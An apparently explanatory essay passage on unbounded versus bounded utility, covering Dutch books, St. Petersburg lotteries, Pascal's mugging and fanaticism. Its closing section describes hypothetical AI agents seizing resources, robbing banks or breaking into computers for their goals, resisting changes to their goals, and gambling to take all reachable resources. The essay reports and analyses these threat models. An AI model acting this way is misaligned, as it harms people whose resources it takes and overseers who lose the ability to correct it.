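The same contradiction follows if each outcome is only a tiny fixed percentage better than the last, rather than twice as good. An agent that doesn't put a ceiling on utility could avoid the contradiction by refusing to rank infinitely good lotteries against each other, but then it would not care about doubling the chance of every good outcome. It could also ignore small probabilities, but that breaks Dominance even for short lists, because mixing lotteries can make a probability small enough for the agent to ignore.

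### Good and bad outcomes without limit

An agent that refuses to rank infinitely good lotteries can still keep a weaker form of Dominance, which compares lotteries only with a single fixed outcome. If every lottery on a list is better than some outcome X, then any mixture of them is better than X. The same holds if every lottery is worse than X. Christiano's second proof shows that even this weaker form fails once outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good.

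Weak Dominance implies that a lottery with utilities +1, −3, +9, −27, … and chances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … is both worse and better than an outcome of utility 0. Each result is twice as likely as the next. If we group the results in pairs from the start, +1 and −3 average −1/3, +9 and −27 average −3, and every later pair also averages below zero, so the whole lottery is worse than 0. If we instead leave +1 by itself and pair the rest, −3 and +9 average +1, −27 and +81 average +9, and every later pair also averages above zero, so the same lottery is better than 0.

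Anyone who gives up weak Dominance accepts that a mixture of lotteries, each better than a sure outcome, may not be better than that outcome. Christiano first thought this meant no longer really using probabilities to make decisions, but he later became more sympathetic to it and offered a replacement, which says that an agent indifferent between X and each of several lotteries must also be indifferent between X and any mixture of them. Suppose the utilities are +1, −2, +4, −8, … with the same chances as before, so that every pair of neighbouring outcomes averages 0. Pairing the outcomes from the first onwards makes the lottery exactly as good as 0. Leaving +1 on its own and pairing the rest makes the lottery an even chance of +1 and of something exactly as good as 0, which is better than 0.

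Christiano suggests that someone committed to unbounded utility stop having preferences over lotteries and describe uncertainty in some other way, which he does not specify.

### McGee's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Vann McGee published one in 1999 against agents with unbounded utility. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents it as a series of bets on a fair coin that is tossed until it lands tails, with a bettor who values money linearly.

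| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails comes on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails comes on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails comes on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

Every bet in the series has a positive expected value, but someone who takes them all always loses $1 overall. If the first tails comes on the first toss, they win $3 on one bet and lose $4 on the next. If it comes on the second toss, they win $9 and lose $10, and so on. Taking only the first four bets is a reasonable gamble, with a 7/8 chance of losing $1 and a 1/16 chance of winning $45. Each further bet turns the previous big win into a loss of $1 and adds a bigger, less likely win, so no wins remain in the full series.

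The expected values in the last column add up to $2, while the expected result of taking every bet is −$1. A commenter in the online discussion *trust in bayes* notes that the two figures must agree if utility is bounded, because the agent then has no use for ever-larger wins. According to the outline of McGee's proof in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, the general version of the coin example requires an agent who has unbounded utility and considers infinitely many states of the world possible.

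Arntzenius and colleagues deny that this makes unbounded utility irrational, and support their view with a puzzle in which the stakes are limited. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and tells Eve she may take as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever else she takes, one more piece leaves her better off. Yet taking every piece would be a disaster, and no sensible theory would require it. Eve should choose among whole sets of pieces. No set is best, but a large finite one is better than none or all. A bettor who faces McGee's bets all at once can reason the same way.

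If the offers come one at a time, the outcome depends on whether the agent can bind itself. If Eve can commit in advance to stopping at a million pieces, she will stay in the Garden. If she can't, and is sure that today's choice won't affect tomorrow's, she will take every piece. The three philosophers think that in this second case she is rational but unlucky to lack the power to commit.

They also point out that the bookmaker could divide each bet among many people, each of whom risks $1 to win more than $2. People with bounded utility would accept if they valued small sums linearly, and the group would still be certain to lose. So McGee's book seems to depend at least as much on the infinite number of bets as on the shape of the utility function.

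### From finitely many cases to countably many

A case in which the agent makes only two choices is harder to dismiss. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe Lin, who values money linearly and holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg lottery. A stranger across town offers her $100 to swap it for ticket B, from a separate but identical game. The taxi costs $50, so the trade looks good and she goes. When she arrives, she learns that ticket B has won $16. Her own ticket, still undecided, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever ticket B had won, so she was certain to end up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home.

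Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into cases that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, it must be at least as good overall, and if it is also strictly better in some case, it must be strictly better overall. Lin prefers ticket B given any particular result for her own ticket, and she prefers her own given any particular result for B, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other. For lotteries with known probabilities, the principle amounts to a countable version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom and is close to Christiano's Dominance.

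With a finite list of cases, this is the sure-thing principle that Leonard Savage made central to decision theory in 1954. Russell and Isaacs argue that some of the best reasons for Savage's version don't depend on the length of the list. People who violate the principle can follow a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another they could have chosen. They sometimes pay to avoid free information, or reject the advice of a friend who has the same aims and prior beliefs but knows more. Lin does all of these things. It is also ordinary to learn the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers, since nobody has a finite list of everything they might see when they look out of a window.

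Lin might avoid the loss by committing to the swap before leaving home, since she would then be following a plan that she prefers to staying. Russell and Isaacs think this approach gives up on decision theory, which would then guide only her first decision. If she can't commit but foresees that she will change her mind, she will refuse the trip. But in a slightly different story, she loses money anyway. Suppose the stranger is coming to tell her what her own ticket has won, and will then offer her ticket B in exchange for that ticket and $100. She knows that any finite prize will disappoint her and that she will accept the offer. She doesn't want that trade now, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, even though she could have listened, kept her ticket and saved the money.

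Arntzenius and colleagues would say that Lin, too, is rational and does badly because she can't bind herself. Russell and Isaacs reply that if this excuse works, it also works for people who violate Savage's finite principle, so it can't justify accepting one principle and rejecting the other. Their reply is persuasive for anyone who accepts the finite principle because of arguments about plans, information and advice. They concede that some other arguments for it, such as those about long-run averages, don't carry over as easily. Precommitment doesn't answer Christiano's proofs, which involve no sequence of choices and no one to exploit the agent.

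The countable principle allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another. For example, someone may consider a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, so that any chance of the aquarium outweighs the park. But the principle rules out an endless series of outcomes, each at least twice as good as the last. Russell and Isaacs show that complete, transitive preferences satisfy the principle exactly when a sequence of bounded utilities, compared lexicographically, can represent them. If a single real number can represent each outcome's value, utility must be bounded.

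Russell and Isaacs are not sure they believe their own conclusion. McGee himself complained that a bounded scale would require a person to give up a thousand years of happiness in the distant future for a chocolate bar today. It doesn't seem confused for a long-lived person to trade a dollar for any chance, however small, of a sufficiently long extension of life. Russell and Isaacs find such preferences especially hard to condemn when the good is other people's lives.

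### Restricting the lotteries

In a comment on Christiano's essay, Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of agency, attributes the problem to the combination of utilities and probabilities. He argues that utility can be unbounded as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for the expected utility to be finite. The agent would then have preferences only over lotteries that meet this condition.

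Such lotteries can still have infinitely many outcomes. One that yields 2^n lives with probability 3/4^n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, has no largest prize, but its expected value is 3 lives. Any mixture of finitely many admissible lotteries is also admissible. Learning something that had probability p > 0 can multiply the expected number of lives by at most 1/p, so it can't make an admissible lottery inadmissible. Within this set, an agent with utility linear in lives satisfies all three of Christiano's conditions, provided Dominance applies only to mixtures that are themselves in the set. The lottery L is not in the set, because its probabilities fall too slowly as the prizes grow.

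The restriction makes an agent's permissible beliefs depend on what it values. If a second agent cares about the square of the number of lives, every term in the example above contributes 3 to its expected utility, so the total is infinite. Both agents could have the same evidence, but only the first would be allowed to believe what that evidence supports. De Blanc's theorems show that if an agent gives every computable hypothesis some weight, no computable unbounded utility function meets the condition. Christiano agrees that a defender of unbounded utility can reject his starting assumption that preferences cover every probability distribution, but Christiano's own beliefs about the number of happy people would then be inadmissible.

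Some philosophers have tried to justify the restriction independently. Jeffrey argues that no bank could pay every prize. Goodsell (2023) replies in *Unbounded Utility* that nobody has to guarantee the prizes. The expectation is infinite as long as the chance of payment doesn't fall too fast as the prizes grow, and it would be odd to use decision theory to settle how much gold or how many lives the universe might contain. Others hold that we know a fair coin won't land heads 100 times in a row, so longer runs have probability zero. Goodsell objects that seeing an early tails would still make us more certain of this, which could not happen if we were already fully certain.

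### Dropping the countable principle

Goodsell keeps the lotteries and rejects the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. He begins his case against it with two St. Petersburg lotteries on the same run of coin tosses. Each pays 2^n if the first tails comes on the nth toss counted, but the first lottery counts from the first toss and the second lottery counts from the second toss. Suppose the second lottery pays 2^n. The first then pays 2 if the opening toss was tails and 2^(n+1) if it was heads, for an average of 2^n + 1. The first lottery is therefore better whatever the second pays, so the countable principle implies that it is better overall, even though both lotteries offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

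Goodsell keeps these principles:

- Preferences are transitive, and the agent can rank any two lotteries.
- Savage's sure-thing principle holds for finite lists of cases.
- If, for every level of utility, one lottery is at least as likely as another to exceed it, the first is at least as good. If it is strictly more likely to exceed some level, it is strictly better. This is called stochastic dominance.

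He proves that these are consistent with each other and with unbounded utility. The main idea is to treat utilities above some cap t as t, and those below −t as −t, so that every lottery has a finite expected utility. One lottery ranks at least as high as another if its capped expectation is never lower once t is high enough. The Petrograd game then ranks above the St. Petersburg lottery, as it should.

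This comparison leaves some pairs unranked. For the lottery with utilities +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, the capped expectation is 0.5 when the cap is 9, −0.25 when it is 27 and 0.875 when it is 81, and the swings keep growing. To rank every pair, Goodsell uses an ultrafilter, a tool also used to construct the hyperreal numbers. The choice of ultrafilter is arbitrary, and it determines whether this lottery is better or worse than 0. Either ranking conflicts with one of Christiano's two groupings, and the theory can allow this conflict only because it no longer requires Dominance for endless lists.

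The theory also supports the usual expected utility calculation for all lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but not for all lotteries with infinitely many. A lottery that yields n units of utility with probability 1/2^n has an expected utility of 2, but its capped expectation is always below 2, so in Goodsell's construction it is worse than a sure 2. Other constructions that meet the same principles give the usual answer, that the two are equally good. Goodsell is suspicious of that answer because the natural argument for it adds up infinitely many contributions, and so relies on the principle he rejects.

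Goodsell thinks these drawbacks are worth accepting because a ceiling on utility has absurd consequences. Suppose n happy lives already bring utility very close to the ceiling. One gamble gives an even chance of providing a chocolate bar to the only person in an otherwise empty world. Another gives an even chance of saving 99n children in a populous world where n people will survive anyway. If n is large enough, an agent with bounded utility chooses the chocolate bar. But Goodsell undermines a different argument for unbounded utility, which relies on the principle that two gambles are equally good if they give each possible person the same prospects. That principle contradicts minimal assumptions about choice when there are infinitely many possible people.

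His consistency proof shows that unbounded utility does not contradict the core of decision theory. But Lin still loses $50, and according to the theory has made no mistake.

### Agents that meet only finitely many outcomes

An agent with unbounded utility cannot both rank every lottery and respect Dominance for infinite mixtures. Each proof of this, however, needs an infinite list of outcomes or bets. If every lottery an agent faces has finitely many outcomes, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies, which allows unbounded utility.

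Christiano doubts that this describes anyone. If only finitely many outcomes are conceivable, one of them is the best, so utility is bounded. Suppose instead that infinitely many are conceivable, but each decision a person faces involves only finitely many. That person's parents make choices that affect how their child would act in any of infinitely many possible decisions, so the parents' own choices would seem to have infinitely many possible outcomes.

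Lin's trip makes sense when the restriction holds. Suppose both tickets pay nothing if the coin has not landed heads within 1,000 tosses. Her ticket is then worth $1,000 to her, and she will swap only if ticket B has won at least $1,024, which has a probability of 1/512. The trip still raises her expected wealth from $1,000 to about $1,939. Her preferences are consistent, but $900 of her ticket's $1,000 value comes from games that last more than 100 tosses, and the chance of such a game is less than one in 10^30.

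## Tiny chances of enormous goods

Even when every prize is finite, it seems unwise to base any decision on chances as remote as those Lin's ticket offers, but avoiding this is harder than it looks.

### The devil's trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. Each later trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

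| Trades | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But someone who makes all 50,000 trades gives up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

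Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to rank such gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features:

- Recklessness: for any sure good, however large, and any chance above zero, however small, some finite prize is so large that the small chance of it is better.
- Timidity: at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in the chance of getting it.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

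To see why, suppose an agent is not timid. Whatever ticket it holds, it would accept a 0.1% cut in its chance of winning in exchange for some larger prize. After 27,618 such cuts the chance is below one in a trillion, and enough further cuts take it below any given positive number. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it prefers the last ticket to the first, so it is reckless. A non-transitive agent could prefer each new ticket to the one before and still prefer the first to the last, but it might then pay to swap back and start again.

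An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless exactly when its utility is unbounded. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the agent prefers a chance p of a prize y to a sure x whenever u(y) is greater than u(x)/p, and such a y is guaranteed to exist only if utility has no upper bound. Diminishing returns don't prevent recklessness unless they also bound utility. An agent with logarithmic utility stops after about 1,000 of the devil's trades, with a 37% chance of about 10^1000 years, but it would keep trading if the devil squared the number of years each time instead of multiplying it by ten.

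### Pascal's mugging

Unlike the devil's offers, which come with known odds, the threat in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) is only a stranger's claim. The stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this arrow notation for huge numbers, 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger again. A very short program can calculate 3^^^^3, so a reasoner that favours simple hypotheses, as AIXI does, gives the threat a probability not nearly small enough to offset the number of lives.

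One reader objected that refusing to pay might just as easily save those people, but this works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly. If the stranger is even slightly more likely to carry out his threat than to do the opposite, that difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution, and he worried that an AI built to reason this way would act on the result of the calculation, whereas a person would dismiss the stranger.

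*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise and uses smaller numbers. In it, Pascal values happy days linearly and without limit. When the mugger offers to return tomorrow with a large sum of money, Pascal can refuse, because he finds bigger promises less believable. The mugger then claims to have magic that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion to the mugger having this power and keeping whatever promise he makes. The contents of Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return, an expected gain of 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

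If the mugger's victim made a mistake, it was committing to a probability before he heard the promise. If his confidence stays above some positive probability p however much the mugger promises, any promise of more than 1/p days will persuade him. If two strangers were equally hard to believe, he would obey the one who promised more. He would be safe if his confidence fell at least as fast as the promises grew, as the philosopher Peter Baumann thinks it should, but de Blanc's theorems show that some kinds of reasoner cannot guarantee this.

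Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that a ceiling on utility protects Pascal only if it is low enough. Suppose his utility function is 1 − e^(−x/k), where x is the number of happy days. Losing a day costs him about 1/k, and the mugger's promise has an expected utility of at most 1/10^16. He therefore refuses every offer if k is below about 10^16 days, or 27 trillion years, but a generous enough mugger can persuade him if k is higher. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* constructs a similar mugging without magic, using realistic beliefs about how everyday actions might, with minute probability, affect humanity's long-term future.

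### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers accept such bargains. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000. One charity would certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. Another is researching whether computers made from positronium, an exotic form of matter, could support blissful minds forever in the distant future. The donation might have one chance in 10^100 of bringing about infinitely many such lives. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice, and would still be better if the malaria charity could save a billion people.

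He admits that this clashes with his own intuition, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, mock jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million.

His arguments don't assume that we should maximise expected value. One of them concerns scale. Suppose an agent would rather save v lives for certain than have a tiny chance ε of saving any number, however large. If it would give up some smaller sure good for an ε chance of something enormous, then its choice changes when we multiply all the quantities by the same amount. If it wouldn't, however small the sure good, then somewhere between ε and certainty there are two almost identical probabilities such that no prize at the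 lower one, however large, is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

Bounded utility leads to the first problem. With k at 1,000 lives, a saturating agent prefers a 50% chance of saving 100 people to saving 40 for certain, but prefers saving 40,000 for certain to a 50% chance of saving 100,000. Wilkinson finds this incoherent because he thinks each life adds the same value however many there are. A defender of bounded utility can agree that each life adds the same value but deny that the acceptable level of risk must be the same at every scale.

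Wilkinson's Indology Objection concerns events that the agent can't affect. Suppose again that an agent prefers saving v lives for certain to an ε chance of saving a vast number V. The agent cares about the total good across history, but is unsure how much there was in the ancient Indus Valley. The safe option raises the total to a given level only if the rest of history falls short of that level by v or less. The risky option does so with probability ε if the rest of history falls short by V or less. If the agent's uncertainty is spread widely enough, shortfalls of up to V are so much more likely than shortfalls of up to v that the risky option has the better chance of reaching every level. The agent must then choose the risky option, by stochastic dominance. But if it would prefer the safe option given any known amount of ancient good, it can predict that it would switch to the safe option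 after learning the amount, whatever it was.

Lin is in the same odd position. She wants to swap her ticket for ticket B, but knows that she will change her mind when she learns what ticket B has won, whatever it is. Kosonen's thesis sets out Jeffrey Russell's general version of this reply, which is that fanatics violate the same principle as their opponents. So the Indology Objection can't favour recklessness unless some narrower version of the principle applies only to people who reject recklessness.

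Russell has also shown that anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must sometimes let distant events affect which option is better, at least when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Take a St. Petersburg ticket that saves 2^n lives with probability 1/2^n, and a slightly worse one that saves 2^n − 1 with the same probability. If distant events don't matter, two of the better tickets, one here and one in another galaxy, must be better than two of the worse ones. Suppose a penny decides which of the worse tickets saves one life and which saves 2 × 2^n − 1. Each ticket still has the right odds, and together they always save 2 × 2^n lives. The better pair saves the same number if both of its tickets depend on the same run of tosses, so it isn't better after all.

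The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and make too few choices for extreme long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that, in ethics, the relevant choices are those of countless agents, so even fanatical policies eventually succeed. If the odds are one in 10^100, that requires a very large number of agents. Kosonen describes a case in which such policies almost certainly never succeed. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a heavily biased coin for humanity, with utopia on heads and fifty years of agony on tails. People accept 20 million times in a row, although the chance of heads ever coming up is less than one in a googolplex, a number with 10^100 zeros. In this case, maximising the expected number of happy days is almost certain to be the worst policy.

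Beckstead and Thomas add that a reckless agent becomes obsessed with infinity. If it would give up a sure good for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast finite prize, it should want the same chance of an infinite prize at least as much. The same reasoning applies to every chance above zero, so the agent should prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. A mugger could therefore promise it an infinite prize instead of specifying a large enough finite one.

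### Stopping near the ceiling

Bounded utility avoids this by making the agent timid. *Summary*, Francis's short account of the paradox, changes the prizes from years of life to lives saved. If the first ticket saves one person for certain and the agent has the saturating utility function with k set to 1,000 lives, the trades go as follows.

| Trades | Lives saved | Chance | Utility if it works | Expected utility |
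|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 0.0952 | 0.0950 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.6321 | 0.6302 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.99995 | 0.9960 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.0000 | 0.9950 |

The agent stops after the fourth trade with an excellent chance of saving 10,000 people, which looks far more sensible than going on to the fifty-thousandth. But it would refuse the fifth trade even if the prize were 10^50 lives, because no prize has a utility above 1. It also becomes more cautious as its utility approaches that limit. If it could save 10,000 people for certain, it would refuse any gamble with more than about a 1 in 22,000 chance of failure, whatever the prize. With 100,000 people, the highest chance of failure it would accept is about 1 in 3 × 10^43. Some researchers want AI systems to be this timid about resources, but such timidity is much harder to defend when the prizes are lives.

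Near the ceiling, trivial considerations can also outweigh enormous ones. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a coin toss gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The alternative gives 10^80 happy years on heads, but an extra second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, the agent rejects the alternative because of that second. A floor under utility has similar effects. Kosonen describes an agent that accepts a 50% risk of vastly more unhappy lives for an equal chance of giving one more person a lollipop.

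The agent's choice can also depend on what someone else does in another galaxy. Suppose a new cure has a 50% chance of working. The agent can distribute the cure, which will save a trillion people if it works, or fund an alternative that can succeed only if the cure fails and has an overall chance of one in 10,000 of saving 1,000 people. Distributing the cure has an expected utility of 0.5 and the alternative only 0.00006, so the agent distributes the cure.

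Now suppose that a team in a distant galaxy will use the same cure to save 10,000 people there if it works. If the agent counts those people, its utility is already 0.99995 whenever the cure works. Saving another trillion adds at most 0.00005, or 0.00002 given the cure's 50% chance of working. The alternative still adds 0.00006, because it helps only when the distant team has failed. The agent, though timid, therefore gives up a 50% chance of saving a trillion people for a one-in-10,000 chance of saving 1,000.

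This reversal happens because the distant rescue depends on the same event as the agent's own plan. If the 10,000 distant people were safe whatever happened, this utility function would divide the value of both options by about 22,000, so their order would not change. Most bounded functions lack that property. For example, an agent whose utility is capped at 50 lives has no reason to save anyone once it knows that 50 people are safe elsewhere.

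### Ignoring small probabilities

Another response is to leave utility unbounded and treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714. Monton thinks we should do it, while the philosopher Nicholas Smith thinks it is permissible. In the simplest version, the agent sets a threshold, ignores every outcome less likely than that, and maximises expected utility over the rest. Pascal can then refuse the mugger if the promised reward is less likely than the threshold.

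The policy helps the person on the deathbed much less. With linear utility and a threshold of one in a million, they accept 13,808 trades and stop with a chance of survival barely above one in a million. A higher threshold would stop them sooner, but *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks.

A threshold also makes decisions depend on how we group risks. Suppose a dam has 100 gates, each with one chance in 10 million of failing this year, and the city below floods if any gate fails. An inspector who considers the gates one at a time, with a threshold of one in a million, finds every repair worthless and makes none. An inspector who treats the repairs as a single project finds that it removes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the threshold, and repairs them all. But even the second inspector would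 repair nothing if she counted "gate 1 fails and the city floods", "gate 2 fails and the city floods" and so on as separate outcomes, because each would fall below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas note that ten happy years could unfold in so many slightly different ways that each is less likely than any given threshold, so even a 50% chance of ten happy years would be worthless if each way counted as a separate outcome.

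Grouping people causes the same problem. Suppose 10 million patients take a drug that has one chance in 10 million of killing each of them. Every patient can ignore the risk, but there is a 63% chance that somebody dies. Kosonen's *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* uses this kind of mismatch to reject the principle that an option is better overall if it is better for each person.

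Beckstead and Thomas offer a more careful version, which they call tail discounting. The agent ranks possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. Listing the gates separately makes no difference, because all the floods are equally bad and stay together in the ranking. With a threshold of one in a million, an inspector who considers the dam alone repairs 90 gates and leaves the last ten, whose combined risk only just reaches the threshold. But if the inspector also considers a worse, unrelated danger that already fills the ignored part at the bottom of the ranking, the last ten gates are worth repairing. Tail discounting is also extremely timid. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above the threshold, of creating one.

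Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that ignoring small probabilities violates both Independence and Continuity, which exposes the agent to a series of trades certain to leave it worse off. Suppose the agent ignores chances below one in a million and holds a ticket that has a 1.5-in-a-million chance of winning a trillion dollars if a coin lands heads, and is void if it lands tails. Before the toss, the ticket's overall chance of winning is 0.75 in a million, so the agent treats it as worthless and pays ten cents to swap it for a dollar if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands heads, the ticket's chance rises above the threshold, and the agent gives up the dollar and another ten cents to get the ticket back. It ends up ten cents poorer on tails and twenty cents poorer on heads than if it had kept the ticket. Kosonen considers several ways for the agent to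 avoid such losses, and concludes that the problem still counts heavily against ignoring small probabilities.

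## Insatiable goals and the pursuit of resources

Pascal and the person on the deathbed only respond to offers. An agent that can plan can also seek more of the good it values, which requires resources such as money, energy, computing power and materials. A long-standing worry about AI with open-ended goals is that it would never have enough resources and would take ours.

### The paperclip maximiser

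In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom's superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. This happens, though nobody in the story wants it, because well-meaning programmers made a mistake when they designed the goal.

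How much an agent would risk for resources depends on how much utility those resources would add. Its values are satiable if a modest amount of resources achieves nearly everything that any amount could. At the other extreme, twice the resources are twice as good. This is true of a paperclip maximiser if its utility equals the number of paperclips and each paperclip takes the same amount of wire.

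The difference matters most when an agent could gamble for everything. Suppose it can either keep what it has or try to seize all 10^30 units of resources within reach, ending up with nothing if it fails. The table shows the minimum probability of success at which each of three agents would try. The logarithmic agent's utility is log(1+x), where x is now units of resources, and the saturating agent's is 1 − e^(−x/k), with k = 100,000 units.

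| What the agent has already | Linear | Logarithmic | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 units | 1 in 10^24 | 20% | 99.995% |
| 10^15 units | 1 in 10^15 | 50% | practically 100% |
| 10^27 units | 0.1% | 90% | practically 100% |
| half of everything | 50% | 99% | practically 100% |

The linear agent will also lose everything through a series of smaller bets. If someone repeatedly offers it double or nothing with a 51% chance of winning, it accepts every time. Starting from a million units, it needs about 80 wins in a row to get the whole 10^30, which has a chance of about one in 2.5 × 10^23. The logarithmic agent refuses the first bet, because it needs a 95% chance of winning before it will stake its million units.

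Diminishing returns give only partial protection, since an agent with logarithmic utility and a million units would still try to seize everything if its chance of success were slightly better than one in five. Satiable values give much more protection. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested that if robustly safe AI proves infeasible, we might reduce the danger by building systems whose demands for resources we could easily satisfy. This was an early form of the idea that we could offer AI systems more than they would expect to gain by rebelling.

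These thresholds apply only to gambles. All three agents would still take more resources if they were free and safe to take.

### Why most goals call for resources

Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would share certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers deliberately counteracted them. The essay *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. More computing power would help it play better, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

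Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means to something else. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals would help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list consists of survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For resources, the argument has five steps:

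1. The agent has a goal that extends into the future, and it chooses actions that it expects to serve that goal.
2. Resources would help with almost any such goal.
3. The agent therefore has some reason to acquire resources.
4. However much it has, it has a reason to acquire more.
5. That reason outweighs the costs of acquiring them, including any harm to people.

The first three steps don't need an unbounded goal. Even a robot whose goal is to win one chess game tomorrow could use more computing power tonight. The fourth step follows easily from an open-ended goal, but Bostrom also supports it by arguing that resources could become extremely easy to acquire. If an agent could build a spacecraft that made copies of itself, a single launch could eventually settle much of the observable universe. The extra resources would then be worth having even if they added very little. An agent whose goals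 concerned only its home planet could use distant matter to build defences around the planet and computers to plan with. Bostrom thinks this expansion might continue indefinitely even with steeply diminishing returns.

The shape of the utility function matters more for the fifth step. A linear agent will accept enormous losses and risks for enough resources, while an agent close to its ceiling has little left to gain and will accept only small ones. Bostrom also notes that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily gather and use resources, and that an agent that starts late may find that its competitors have already taken everything.

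### Exactly one million paperclips

Asking for a fixed amount may not stop an agent from seeking more resources. Suppose designers tell an agent to make exactly one million paperclips, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Utility then has a ceiling, and making more paperclips would count as failure. But the agent can't be certain that it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted or some of the clips might be faulty. If it is 99.9% sure, its expected utility is 0.999. Better instruments and another count might raise its confidence to 99.99%, which would add 0.0009. If no other action adds more, a maximiser will get the instruments and then look for better ones.

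Bostrom makes this point about an agent that wants just 32 paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter in his later book, uses ten paperclips instead. It lists the case under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI diverts most resources into infrastructure at our expense. The ceiling limits how much utility the agent can still gain, here to 0.001, but not the resources it will use to gain it.

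Bostrom adds that the agent would continue like this only if doing so had no relevant downside, so designers could try penalising it for using resources. Suppose each round of checking uses one unit of resources and removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, and the designers subtract 0.000001 from the agent's utility for each unit it uses.

| Round | Confidence afterwards | Utility gained | Charge |
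|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.0009 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 99.999% | 0.00009 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 0.000009 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 99.99999% | 0.0000009 | 0.000001 |

The agent stops after three rounds because the charge for a fourth would exceed the gain. Even if the charge were a thousand times smaller, the agent would stop after six.

The agent stops so soon because its doubt shrinks so fast. Suppose instead that r units of checking leave a doubt of 0.001/(1+r), so that halving the doubt takes about twice as much checking. With a penalty of c per unit, the agent maximises 1 − 0.001/(1+r) − cr, and it stops when 1 + r equals the square root of 0.001/c. At a penalty of 0.000001 it uses about 31 units, but at 10^−30 it uses about 3 × 10^13. The penalty can also be too high. If making the paperclips takes 1,000 units and the penalty is above about 0.001 per unit, the total penalty exceeds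 the value of success, and the agent makes none.

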